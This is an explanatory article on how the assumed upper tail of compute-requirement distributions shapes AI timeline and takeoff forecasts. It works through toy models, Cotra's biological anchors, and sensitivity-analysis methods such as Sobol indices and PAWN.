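# How much long-tail assumptions drive the conclusions of AI timeline and takeoff models

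## What is the long tail in an AI timeline model?

An AI timeline model gives a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone, such as the ability to do all the cognitive work that people now do. A takeoff model estimates how long AI takes to go from one level of capability or automation to a much higher one. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the policy research organisation RAND, that such models increasingly shape expectations and investment in AI, and that a modest change in some of the inputs can shift a forecast by decades.

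How much computation, skill or automation the milestone requires is an especially hard input to estimate, because nobody has reached the milestone and measured it. The forecaster therefore supplies a probability distribution over possible requirements, called a requirement distribution. The long tail is the upper end of this distribution, which represents the chance that the milestone needs far more than the forecaster's best guess.

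### From a requirement to a date

In the basic procedure, the forecaster guesses how much of some input the milestone needs, projects how fast the available amount will grow, and finds the date when it reaches the amount needed. In many models the input is computation, or "compute", because the amount used to train an AI system predicts the system's performance fairly well.

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. An Nvidia H100, a chip that AI companies use for training, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, or 3 × 10²² a year, according to *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates that training AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 10²³ FLOP. One H100 would need a little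 over three years for that. (TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.) Forecasters mostly count in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, so 3 OOMs is a factor of 1,000.

Better algorithms get the same result from less computation, which raw FLOP counts don't reflect. The studies that Epoch AI cites find that the compute a neural network needs for a given score halves every 9 to 16 months. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying physical computation by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP with algorithms ten times as efficient as those of a base year counts as 10²⁷ effective FLOP.

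An example with invented round numbers shows the whole calculation. Suppose that the largest training run today uses 10²⁷ effective FLOP and that the milestone needs 10³³. The gap is 6 OOMs. Sarma and colleagues put the growth of physical training compute at roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. Multiplying by the algorithmic gains gives something between sevenfold and fifteenfold a year, so call it tenfold, or one OOM. Six OOMs then take six years. In symbols:

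years to milestone = (log₁₀ R − log₁₀ C) / g

where R is the requirement, C is the largest training run today and g is the growth of effective compute in OOMs per year.

Forecasters draw requirements on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step is another factor of ten, for two reasons. The first is that the input grows by multiplication, so while growth stays steady, equal distances on the scale take equal amounts of time. In the example, a requirement ten times higher takes one more year to reach, whether it rises from 10³⁰ to 10³¹ or from 10⁴⁰ to 10⁴¹. The second is that the uncertainty is so wide. Cotra's median estimates for one family of hypotheses alone run from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, and on an ordinary scale everything below the top of that range would be squeezed against the left edge of the chart.

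A high requirement gives a late date, so the upper tail of the requirement distribution contributes to the late tail of the date forecast. Slower growth in training compute can make that late tail longer. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives a significant chance that growth will slow as developers run into limits on chip production, investment and energy. If growth in the example fell to one OOM every three years once training runs had reached 10³³, a requirement of 10³⁹ would take 24 years to meet, instead of the 12 it would take with steady growth. Dates for requirements below 10³³ would not change.

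### The middle of a forecast and its tail

A distribution over requirements gives a distribution over dates. Forecasters often compute it by Monte Carlo simulation, running the model many times, each time with inputs drawn at random from their distributions. They then report quantiles, the values below which given shares of the probability lie. The 10th percentile is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 10% chance of happening, and the median, or 50th percentile, is the date by which the chance is 50%. The upper tail is the part of the distribution beyond a high quantile, often the 90th percentile, though there is no agreed cutoff.

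Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, gave a long-tailed forecast in December 2025 for the full automation of coding. The 10th percentile was mid-2027, the median mid-2032 and the 90th percentile 2085, so the 90th percentile was more than fifty years after the median, while the 10th was five years before it. With Lifland's settings, the model had given a median of late 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2062. Lifland then used judgement to move the median about a year and a half later and the 90th percentile 23 years later, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data.

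How far a tail stretches depends on its shape, and forecasters who agree about the middle of a distribution can still disagree about that shape. Suppose three forecasters all put the median requirement at 10³³ effective FLOP, with a 50% chance that the true value is within 1.5 OOMs of it. The first believes there is a ceiling and spreads the probability evenly across the orders of magnitude from 10³⁰ to 10³⁶, so the tail is bounded. The second uses a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, which has a thin tail that never ends but whose probability soon becomes negligible. The third uses a Cauchy distribution on the same scale, which also has a single peak but falls off much more slowly. Its tail is heavy, meaning that extreme values keep noticeable probability.

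| Tail | Chance that the requirement exceeds 10³⁶ | Exceeds 10³⁹ | Exceeds 10⁴⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thin | 9% | 0.3% | about 1 in 30 million |
| Heavy | 15% | 8% | 4% |

The three agree on the date by which the milestone is as likely as not. They would react very differently if training runs reached 10³⁹ and the milestone had still not come. The first forecaster would simply have been wrong. The second would expect success almost at once, with less than a 1% chance that the milestone needs a further factor of 1,000. The third would put that chance at about two in three. (The labels depend on the scale. In plain FLOP, the second forecaster's distribution is a log-normal, which mathematicians count as heavy-tailed too.)

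A forecaster can go further and put some probability at infinity, meaning that no amount of compute would be enough. If that probability is 10%, the chance that the milestone has arrived approaches 90% over time but never exceeds it, so the 95th percentile has no date. Cotra did something close to this. The report gives about 10% to requirements above all of its reference points, represents them on the chart with an arbitrary "dummy distribution", and counts those cases as no transformative AI this century. Probability assigned this way can reflect the belief that present training methods could not find a capable enough system at any scale, or the belief that the requirement is finite but out of reach for the period in question. The two beliefs have the same effect on a forecast that stops in 2100.

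Evidence constrains the low end of a compute requirement more than the high end. Each big training run that fails to produce the milestone suggests that the requirement is higher than the compute used in that run. AlphaStar cost around $1 million to train, and Cotra reasoned that if that much compute or a few orders of magnitude more were enough, some company would probably have built transformative AI already. Cotra therefore ruled out everything below 10²³ FLOP and gave less weight to values up to 10²⁷. No comparable observation rules out very high requirements. Partial successes do count against them, since machine learning has made substantial progress on object recognition and motor control with vastly less computation than evolution used to produce those abilities. But inferring the milestone's requirement from those successes takes further argument, and people who disagree about that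 argument will draw different tails.

### A second thing called a long tail

Economists who study automation also use the term "long tail", but in a different sense. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) break human work down into small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs to perform them. (They use AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can perform all the tasks that humans can.) The long tail is the set of tasks at the hard end of this ranking. Adding up numbers in a spreadsheet is near the easy end, while walking on two legs over uneven ground is much further along, even though it feels effortless to people. As technology improves, the frontier of automation moves along the ranking, and machines can perform all the tasks behind it.

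This is the task-difficulty tail, a real spread among many tasks. The requirement tail is uncertainty about a single threshold. Either can exist without the other. If we knew for certain that the easiest tasks need 10²⁸ effective FLOP and the hardest need 10⁴⁰, the task-difficulty tail would be long but the requirement tail would have no width. Automation would advance gradually over years on a known schedule. If instead every task became possible at the same unknown threshold, somewhere between 10²⁸ and 10⁴⁰ effective FLOP, there would be no task-difficulty tail but the requirement tail would be long. All the tasks would then become automatable at once, after an unknown delay.

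Evidence about the spread of task difficulty is different from evidence about a single threshold. Researchers can sample tasks by collecting many pieces of real work, recording which ones each generation of AI systems manages, and tracking the share that remains. The hardest tasks are difficult to sample fairly, because work that takes months or that nobody knows how to grade is awkward to put in a test. A single threshold has one value, which researchers can observe only when AI crosses it. Until then, forecasters have lower bounds from attempts that fell short and arguments by analogy, such as comparisons with the brain. If AI systems came to do 80% of the tasks in some set, that would be direct evidence about the spread of difficulty, but using it to estimate the threshold for the whole set would require an assumption about how hard the last 20% are.

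The definition of the milestone links the two tails. If the milestone is full automation, meaning AI could do every task in a stated set, the hardest task determines the requirement. Suppose every task needs at least 10³⁰ effective FLOP, and each further OOM halves the share of tasks still out of reach. AI can do 90% of tasks at 3.3 OOMs above 10³⁰, 99% at 6.6 and 99.9% at about 10. At one OOM a year, each extra nine takes three years and four months, and AI never reaches 100%. This is a Pareto distribution, which Korinek and Suh use for a "business-as-usual" scenario where technology automates a constant fraction of the remaining tasks in each period. Their alternative is a bounded distribution, which has a hardest task and therefore a date for full automation. They justify the bound by the finite computing capacity of the human brain.

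The wording of a milestone can therefore matter as much as any number in the model. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Some of that gap reflects the extra time needed to deploy a technology, and some may come from how the questions were worded, since rephrasing alone has moved answers by ten to fifteen years.

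Epoch AI's model has a separate setting for each tail. Users choose the effective compute needed for full automation and how many orders of magnitude earlier the automated share of tasks begins to rise. Raising the first number alone delays the whole process, while raising the second makes it start sooner and run more gradually.

### The families of model

Published models fall roughly into four families, which lean on the two tails to different degrees.

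Compute-requirement models, such as Cotra's, estimate how much training compute the milestone needs, often by comparison with the human brain or evolution, and when somebody could afford it.

Takeoff models also include the work AI does to improve itself. Their results depend heavily on the effective FLOP gap, which is how much more effective compute AI needs to do all cognitive tasks than to do 20% of them.

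Time-horizon models extrapolate the length of tasks that AI systems can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. In the AI Futures model, changing one setting for how this trend bends can move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049, according to *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities.

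Economic automation models, such as Korinek and Suh's, start from the distribution of task difficulty and derive output and wages from it. In these models, wages may rise forever if the tail of hard tasks is endless and thick enough, but they collapse if the tail is bounded and automation reaches the end of it.

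## Which outputs of a forecast depend on the tail?

Published timeline models have many inputs, so it can be hard to tell which part of which distribution caused a forecast to change. The formula that turns a requirement into a date is simple enough to check by hand. If only the requirement is uncertain, any difference between two forecasts must come from its distribution, and we can see how much of that difference comes from the tail.

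### A toy model with two tails

Suppose the largest training run today uses 10²⁷ effective FLOP, the median estimate of the requirement is 10³⁶, and effective compute grows by half an OOM a year, or a little over threefold. (The recent pace is faster. These numbers are only for illustration.) The median arrival is then 18 years away:

years to milestone = (36 − 27) / 0.5 = 18

Counting from the end of 2026, that is the end of 2044.

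Two forecasters accept all of this and agree about the lower half of the distribution, which follows a normal curve on the logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of 3 OOMs. Both also give a 25% chance that the requirement exceeds about 10³⁸, but they disagree about how to spread that 25% over the higher values. One continues the normal curve, which has a thin tail. The other uses a Student-t distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, which has a heavy tail, and sets its scale to 2.48 OOMs so that the two upper quartiles coincide.

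Between the median and the upper quartile, the arrival times under the normal and t distributions never differ by more than six weeks, but the two curves diverge sharply further out. A requirement more than 20 OOMs above the median is about 30 million times less likely than one more than 10 OOMs above it under the normal distribution, but only about four times less likely under the t distribution.

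This large difference barely shows in most of the forecast. The median is 18 years for both forecasters. The 90th percentile is 25.7 years with the thin tail and 27.3 with the heavy one, and the gap is still under five years at the 95th percentile. It is much larger beyond that. The 99th percentile is 32 years with the thin tail and 52.5 with the heavy one, and the 99.9th is 37 years with the thin tail and 129 with the heavy one.

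The 90th percentile stays the same however we rearrange the 10% of probability above it. The shape of the tail can affect a percentile only by changing how much probability lies below that point.

### A chance of never

Now suppose both forecasters put 5% on "never" and scale everything else down to 95%.

| Output (years from now, unless stated) | Thin tail | Heavy tail | Thin tail, 5% never | Heavy tail, 5% never |
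|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 10.3 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Median | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| 90th percentile | 25.7 | 27.3 | 27.7 | 32.0 |
| 99th percentile | 32.0 | 52.5 | no date | no date |
| Chance of no arrival by the end of 2100 | about 0 | 0.4% | 5.0% | 5.4% |
| Mean | 18.0 | 19.1 | infinite | infinite |

Putting 5% of the probability on the milestone never arriving moves the median by less than five months. It moves the 90th percentile more, and the gap between the two tails at that percentile grows from 1.7 years to 4.3. This is because the 90th percentile of the whole forecast is now roughly the 95th percentile of the cases in which the milestone does arrive, which is further out, where the two tails have begun to separate.

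The mean is infinite, however early the other 95% of arrivals are, because it includes a 5% chance that the milestone never arrives. Replacing "never" with a large number of years doesn't help, because the chosen number then determines the mean. With the thin tail, counting "never" as 1,000 years gives a mean of 67 years, and counting it as 10,000 gives 517. A forecaster can still report the mean among the cases where the milestone arrives, which is 18 or 19.1 years depending on the tail, but that figure leaves out the 5% chance that it never does.

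### How the growth path stretches or squeezes the tail

So far compute has grown steadily. A slowdown would lengthen the late tail, and a speed-up would shorten it. In the table below, all three paths grow by half an order of magnitude a year until training runs reach 10³⁶, so they have the same median. They differ only in how fast compute grows after that.

| Growth after 10³⁶ | 90th percentile, thin / heavy | 99th percentile, thin / heavy | No arrival by the end of 2100, heavy |
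|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 25.7 / 27.3 | 32.0 / 52.5 | 0.4% |
| Half as fast | 33.4 / 36.7 | 45.9 / 87.0 | 1.5% |
| Each OOM takes 10% less time than the one before | 24.7 / 25.8 | 28.4 / 34.8 | 0 |

Halving the growth rate at year 18 doubles every wait beyond that year, and so doubles the disagreement between the two forecasters. An earlier slowdown also moves the median forecast. If the growth rate halves after only four years, when training runs have reached 10²⁹, the remaining 7 OOMs to the median requirement take 28 years instead of 14, and the median forecast goes from 18 years to 32. Changing the requirement tail can't move the median forecast this way if the median requirement stays at 10³⁶.

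Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, found the same pattern in a model with more structure. Their milestones are time horizons, which they assume depend on effective compute. They also assume that better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute too. If both time horizon and compute have grown at constant rates, as they roughly did from 2019 to 2025, it follows that

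growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

where c is a constant. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of time horizon. The authors then fed in OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrived in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate the delay was seven years. Harder milestones slip further because more of the journey to them falls in the slow period.

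METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Whitfill and colleagues extrapolated a trend with a seven-month doubling time, so their dates now look too late. The uneven delays don't depend on those dates, and they may even be too small. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for diminishing returns to compute, which their data weakly suggested, the delay to one-week tasks rose from two years to seven.

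Their model leaves out the opposite possibility, that AI speeds up its own development enough to make up for scarce compute. The last row of the table is a crude version of this. The first OOM beyond 10³⁶ takes the usual two years, the next takes 1.8, the next 1.62, and so on. These times never total more than 20 years, so no finite requirement can push the date beyond year 38. Physical limits would eventually stop growth like this, but even a few OOMs of it shrink the gap at the 99th percentile from 20.5 years to 6.4. This effect also depends on AI being useful for AI research before it reaches the milestone, because otherwise it could not bring the date forward.

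### Sorting the outputs

Early percentiles and the median depend very little on the requirement tail, and replacing the thin tail with the heavy one leaves the median of 2044 unchanged. They depend on where the middle of the requirement distribution is and how fast compute grows, so an objection to the 2044 median would need to address those two assumptions.

There are two exceptions. The first occurs when a forecaster moves probability into the tail from elsewhere. The 5% probability of never reaching the milestone delayed the median by only a few months, but 30% would push it to about 21.4 years, because the median would then be the 71st percentile of the cases in which the milestone is reached. Similarly, when training runs pass low requirements without reaching the milestone, the probability on those requirements has to move to higher ones.

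The second exception is a milestone with several requirements. Suppose it needs ten abilities, each with a threshold drawn independently from the toy distribution. The milestone arrives when the last ability does, so its median date is roughly the 93rd percentile for any one ability. That is 27 years with thin tails and 30 with heavy ones. With a hundred abilities, the medians are 33 and 60 years. The difficulties of real abilities are probably strongly correlated, which would narrow the gap between the thin-tailed and heavy-tailed medians. Still, the median for "AI can do everything" may depend on the tail, unlike the median for a single threshold.

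Later percentiles depend more on the tail, and the percentile at which this starts to matter depends partly on growth. With steady growth, the assumed shape of the tail has fairly little effect on the 90th percentile but almost entirely determines the 99th.

The chance of no arrival by 2100 depends almost entirely on the tail. With steady growth, the milestone would arrive after 2100 only if it required more than 10⁶⁴ effective FLOP, 28 OOMs above the median. The probability of that is less than one in a billion billion under the thin tail and one in 260 under the heavy tail. Both are much smaller than the 5% chance of never, which the forecaster entered directly. When a model's output includes a 5% chance of no transformative AI this century, it is worth checking whether that number was an input.

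The mean is the output most sensitive to the tail. The mean date is only about a year later with the heavy tail than with the thin one, but a Cauchy tail, one step heavier, has no finite mean, even with no probability on the milestone never being reached. The unit also matters. In plain FLOP, the mean requirement under the thin tail is about 10⁴⁶, ten OOMs above the median, because a few enormous values dominate the average. Under the heavy tail it is infinite. The expected value of anything proportional to the FLOP count, such as the cost of the training run that reaches the milestone, is therefore also dominated by extreme values or infinite, even when the expected date looks reasonable.

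### Three ways to test sensitivity

*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes uncertainty analysis, which measures how uncertain a prediction is, from sensitivity analysis, which identifies the inputs responsible for that uncertainty. A Monte Carlo simulation that produces a spread of dates is an uncertainty analysis. There are several ways to do a sensitivity analysis.

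The most familiar method is to change one input at a time. The modeller moves one input to a low and then a high value while holding the others at their central values, records the change in the output, and repeats this for each input. In the toy model, moving the requirement from its 10th to its 90th percentile under the thin tail moves the date from 10.3 to 25.7 years. Lowering growth from 0.8 to 0.3 OOMs a year moves it from 11.3 to 30 years.

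Changing one input at a time is easy to do and explain, but it misses what happens when two inputs are unfavourable together. A 90th-percentile requirement adds 7.7 years to the median, and growth of 0.3 adds 12, which together would put the date 37.7 years away. Separate changes add up like this only in a linear model. Running this model with both changes gives 42.8 years, because each extra OOM takes longer when growth is slow.

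Changing one input at a time misses a larger share of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. Saltelli and colleagues picture the combinations as a cube and show that this method never leaves the sphere that fits inside it. With three inputs, the sphere fills about half the cube. With ten, it fills about 0.25%, and the unexplored remainder includes all the corners, where several inputs are extreme at once. Long delays in a timeline model tend to come from those corners, where the requirement is high and growth is slow. In the 280 highly cited papers that Saltelli and colleagues reviewed, 42% of the sensitivity analyses changed one input at a time, although only about 7% of the models were clearly linear.

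Changing one input at a time also gives little information about the shape of a tail. If the high value is the 90th percentile, the test doesn't cover the values above it.

A second method is to replace an input's whole distribution and rerun the simulation. Going from the thin tail to the heavy one was one such swap. Statisticians have long studied these swaps. Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* describes a field that examines how much conclusions change when uncertain inputs change, including when a whole class of prior distributions replaces a single one. Swapping can test tail shape directly, but two distributions usually differ in several ways at once, and the result doesn't show which difference mattered.

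The third method divides up the variance of the output, a measure of its spread, among the inputs. The shares are called Sobol indices. For an input X and an output Y, the first-order index is

S = V[E(Y | X)] / V(Y)

To calculate the index for an input X, we fix X at one value, let the other inputs vary, and average the output Y. We repeat this for every value of X, then divide the variance of those averages by the total variance of Y. An index of 0.7 means that learning X would remove 70% of the variance in Y on average. The total index adds the variance that X causes in combination with other inputs.

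To divide the variance among inputs, the toy model needs a second uncertain input. Suppose an OOM of growth takes one, two or three years, each equally likely, independently of the requirement. With the thin tail, the growth rate accounts for 56% of the variance, the requirement for 38%, and their interaction for the remaining 6%. These shares are a sensible summary, since both inputs matter and growth matters somewhat more.

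### Why variance fails when the tail is heavy

With the heavy tail, the indices have no true values, because a t distribution with 2 degrees of freedom has infinite variance. A simulation will still produce estimates, since any finite number of runs has a finite variance. The share of variance attributed to the growth rate would typically come out near 30% in ten thousand runs and a little over 20% in a million. It drifts towards zero as the modeller adds runs, because more runs bring in more extreme requirements. Yet the growth rate matters as much as ever to the median and to every early percentile.

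*Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) notes that the indices may change with the assumed distributions while the relative importance of the inputs remains stable. In the toy model, however, growth ranks first with the thin tail and second with the heavy one.

Runs that never reach the forecast milestone have an infinite arrival time, which leaves the variance undefined unless the modeller replaces those values or drops the runs. If, for example, 5% of runs never reach it and the software records them as 1,000 years, those runs cause 99.8% of the variance. The input that determines whether a run reaches the milestone then appears to be the only one that matters. Recording the runs as 100 years instead lowers their share to 78%. Dropping them keeps the variance finite but removes the cases that a study of the tail is about.

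The same distortion occurs in models unrelated to AI. *Comparison of global sensitivity analysis methods for a fire spread model* (Chen and Li, 2024) examines a model of Australian wildfires with four inputs: temperature, humidity, wind speed and fuel age. When wind speed exceeds 5 kilometres an hour, the model switches to a formula that gives much faster spread. The average wind speed was 4.7 kilometres an hour, and the roughly one-quarter of runs above the threshold gave the output a heavy tail. Wind had a total Sobol index of 0.92, compared with 0.10 for humidity. But humidity ranked first on two of the three other measures tested, because it changed the fire's speed in nearly all runs, while wind mattered mainly in those above the threshold.

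One of those two measures, PAWN, uses the cumulative curve, which gives the chance that the output is below each possible value. PAWN fixes an input, finds the largest vertical gap between the new curve and the original, and averages that gap over the values of the input. A requirement of 10⁵⁰ and one of 10¹⁰⁰ affect the curve almost equally, because the curve depends only on how many runs lie below each date. PAWN can also handle runs that return "never", which make the curve level off at 95%. In the toy model, the PAWN index for the growth rate changes little, from 0.37 with the thin tail to 0.36 with the heavy one, while its Sobol index falls sharply. According to the documentation of the SAFE Toolbox, a software package for sensitivity analysis, users can also focus PAWN on part of the output range, such as extreme values.

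Chen and Li recommend choosing among these measures according to the decision at hand. A planner who cares mostly about rare, very fast fires might have good reason to focus on the wind. For timelines, a simple precaution is to analyse a bounded output, such as whether the milestone arrives by 2040, or whether it arrives by 2100. A yes-or-no output always has a finite variance, so even Sobol indices work on it. The ranking of inputs can differ between the two dates.

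### What the 2026 review found

In a review of surveys, prediction markets and models, Sarma and colleagues call the sensitivity of compute-based models to their parameters "extreme". In Cotra's model, they single out the estimates of how efficient biological brains are. They say the output of Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model depends mostly on how quickly AI takes over research tasks and how far this can go. They add that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested either model.

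The review also rates compute trends, the level of investment and the general shift towards earlier forecasts as robust signals for decision-makers. It gives specific dates a low rating, partly because no forecaster has a track record on AGI and partly because the dates are sensitive to model parameters. It recommends that other researchers independently rebuild the main models, test their key parameters and keep a common record of each model's assumptions.

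The review based this judgement on the literature and ran no sensitivity analysis of its own. Language models did most of the drafting, with human researchers directing and checking it. The verdict is also about parameters in general rather than the tail specifically. In the toy model, raising the whole requirement distribution by 5 OOMs delays every date by ten years, and estimates of the brain's computing capacity differ by several OOMs. A forecast can therefore be extremely sensitive to its parameters even if its median doesn't depend on the shape of the tail. Testing whether the median depends on the tail requires changing the tail alone.

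### A clean test of the tail

The most common way to try a wider distribution is to raise the standard deviation. In the toy model, raising it from 3 OOMs to 5 moves the 99th percentile from 32 years to 41, but it also moves the 10th percentile from 10.3 years to 5.2. Because this increases uncertainty about early arrival too, comparing the two forecasts doesn't isolate the effect of the tail.

A clean test keeps the median and both quartiles fixed and changes only the distribution beyond the upper quartile. The other inputs should keep the same distributions, and any dependence between inputs should stay the same. Ideally, each run also uses the same random draws for the other inputs, so that sampling noise doesn't add to the differences. The modeller then compares early percentiles, late percentiles and the chance of no arrival by a fixed date, and includes the mean only if it exists in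 every version of the model.

Testing only one alternative tail doesn't show much about how sensitive the 90th percentile is to the tail's shape. With only the median and quartiles fixed, the last quarter of the probability can fall anywhere above 22 years, so the 90th percentile could be anywhere from 22 years to never. It moved by less than two years between the normal and the t distribution because both fall away smoothly from a single peak. A forecaster might instead believe that the milestone probably needs something near 10³⁶, but that there is a 15% chance that the whole approach is wrong and the requirement is closer to 10⁵⁰. That forecast can have the same median and quartiles, but its 90th percentile is about 46 years.

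## How much does the tail move forecasts based on brains and evolution?

Later models took their requirement distributions from Cotra's 2020 report, widely known as Biological Anchors. According to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Tom Davidson's takeoff model and GATE both set their compute requirements by its method. Cotra's report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten. In 2026, the same blog's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judged that a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible.

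### Six anchors and their weights

A biological anchor is a quantity from nature, such as the computation a brain performs, used as a starting point for guessing what a machine would need. Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020, and built six hypotheses on different anchors.

The lifetime hypothesis starts from the computation a brain performs while a child grows up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. Machines learn less efficiently than children. GPT-3, a 2020 language model, trained on roughly a hundred lifetimes of reading, for example. Cotra therefore set the median 3 orders of magnitude higher.

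Three neural-network hypotheses start from the brain's size instead. They assume a model that performs about 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of its experience, ten times the brain's rate, and that has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The cost of training is then

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the FLOP per second of experience, P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of data points needed to train them. H is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience that goes into one data point. Predicting the next word has a horizon of about a second, because the model finds out at once whether it was right. Learning to run a project could have a horizon of months. The three hypotheses differ only in H.

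The genome hypothesis also assumes brain-sized computation and a horizon of years, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. The evolution hypothesis adds up the computation in all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons.

| Hypothesis | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (about 30 seconds) | 10³¹ | 20% |
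| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (about 9 hours) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (about a year) | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | none given | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's judgement of how likely each hypothesis is to be right. The combined distribution is a mixture, so a simulation picks a hypothesis according to these weights, then draws a requirement from that hypothesis's distribution.

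Combining the anchors as a weighted mixture preserves long tails. *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* reports that David Roodman, who reviewed the draft in 2020, objected mainly to its "ecumenical" approach. An alternative is to treat the anchors as independent estimates of the same number and multiply their distributions, which favours values where they overlap. Suppose the medium-horizon and evolution hypotheses were both bell curves with a standard deviation of 4 OOMs. An equal mixture would give an 8% chance that the requirement exceeds 10⁴⁵ FLOP, while multiplying them would give 0.5%. Mixing seems right if the hypotheses are rival accounts of what training involves, as Cotra's mostly are. But the most pessimistic hypothesis then keeps its whole tail, reduced only by its weight, however little probability the others give to those values.

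### Where the upper tail comes from

The horizon length accounts for about six of the seven orders of magnitude between the short-horizon and long-horizon medians. Cotra called it the biggest source of uncertainty in those hypotheses. A long horizon may be necessary if a transformative model has to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution selected for that ability over whole generations, and a training run might likewise have to let the model spend months on each new skill before scoring the result. But a short horizon may be enough, because much useful work gives quick feedback and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones.

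Real training would mix horizons, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. In one of Cotra's illustrations, a fixed fraction of the data trains the skills with the shortest horizon, the same fraction of what remains trains the next shortest, and so on. Nobody could measure that fraction in 2020. Lowering it from 80% to 20% raises the effective horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years and the compute requirement by about 5 orders of magnitude.

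The evolution hypothesis makes up the next part of the tail. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, and that each had a nervous system like that of a nematode, a tiny worm, which performed about 10,000 FLOP a second. Together they would have performed 10²⁵ FLOP a second for about 10¹⁶ seconds.

The last 10% of the probability covers the possibility that training transformative AI takes more computation than evolution used, which Cotra counted as no transformative AI this century. Cotra argued against giving this more weight because AlphaStar's entire training run used less computation than one second of evolution. If training were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, but it played StarCraft II well. Cotra thought 25% could be defensible but couldn't see how anyone would defend 50%.

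Cotra adjusted the low end of each hypothesis's distribution to account for training runs that had already fallen short. This removed about 30% of the probability from the lifetime hypothesis, about 10% from the short-horizon hypothesis, and less than 5% from each of the others. Cotra also counted the lost probability as evidence against the hypotheses, and gave the lifetime hypothesis a low weight partly for that reason.

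### How far the tail moves the dates

A little over 20% of the probability in the 2020 forecast fell after 2100. Cotra entered 10 points of that directly. Under the evolution hypothesis, transformative AI had roughly an even chance of arriving by 2100, which accounts for another 5 points. The upper ends of the other hypotheses account for the rest.

Raising the probability that the requirements exceed evolution's from 10% to 25%, and scaling everything else down to match, lowers the chance of arrival by 2100 from 80% to 67%. The median moves twelve years later, to about 2064, when the original forecast reached 60%. Removing the 10% would make the median only about three years earlier. The delay is so much larger partly because Cotra expected spending on compute to grow more slowly by the middle of the century.

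A rough reconstruction separates the requirement from the growth path. In it, each hypothesis has a bell curve around its median with a standard deviation of 4 orders of magnitude, about wide enough to match the amounts Cotra cut from the low end.

| Weights | Median requirement (power of ten) | 75th percentile (power of ten) |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 35.2 | 39.7 |
| Evolution's 10% counted as "never" | 35.3 | 41.2 |
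| "Never" raised to 25%, the rest scaled down | 36.8 | never |
| Medium horizon only, with 10% "never" | 35.1 | 38.4 |
| All neural-network weight on the short horizon | 32.4 | 36.9 |
| All neural-network weight on the long horizon | 38.2 | 41.9 |

The median hardly depends on where the evolution hypothesis is placed. It depends far more on the horizon, which shifts it by almost 6 OOMs between the last two rows. Keeping only the medium-horizon hypothesis changes little because the weights happen to balance around it, with 35% on hypotheses that require less compute and 35% on those that require more. Astral Codex Ten likewise observes that the full model's estimates barely change when only that anchor is left.

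We can also use the reconstruction to repeat the adjustment for failed attempts. If runs equivalent to 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms had failed to produce transformative AI, ruling out everything below that level would raise the probability of "never" from 10% to only about 11%. A forecaster who starts with a small probability of "never" would need to see many more failures before that probability became large.

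Cotra also published conservative and aggressive versions of the forecast, with medians of about 2090 and 2040. In the conservative version, the chance of arrival by 2100 is not much more than half, compared with almost 80% in the best guess. These versions change the growth of compute and algorithms as well as the anchors' weights, so the fifty-year gap between their medians reflects all the model's inputs together.

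### Is evolution an upper bound?

The evolution hypothesis has only 10% of the weight, but it also serves as an upper limit on the compute needed. If blind natural selection produced intelligence with 10⁴¹ FLOP, engineers should be able to do it with no more than that.

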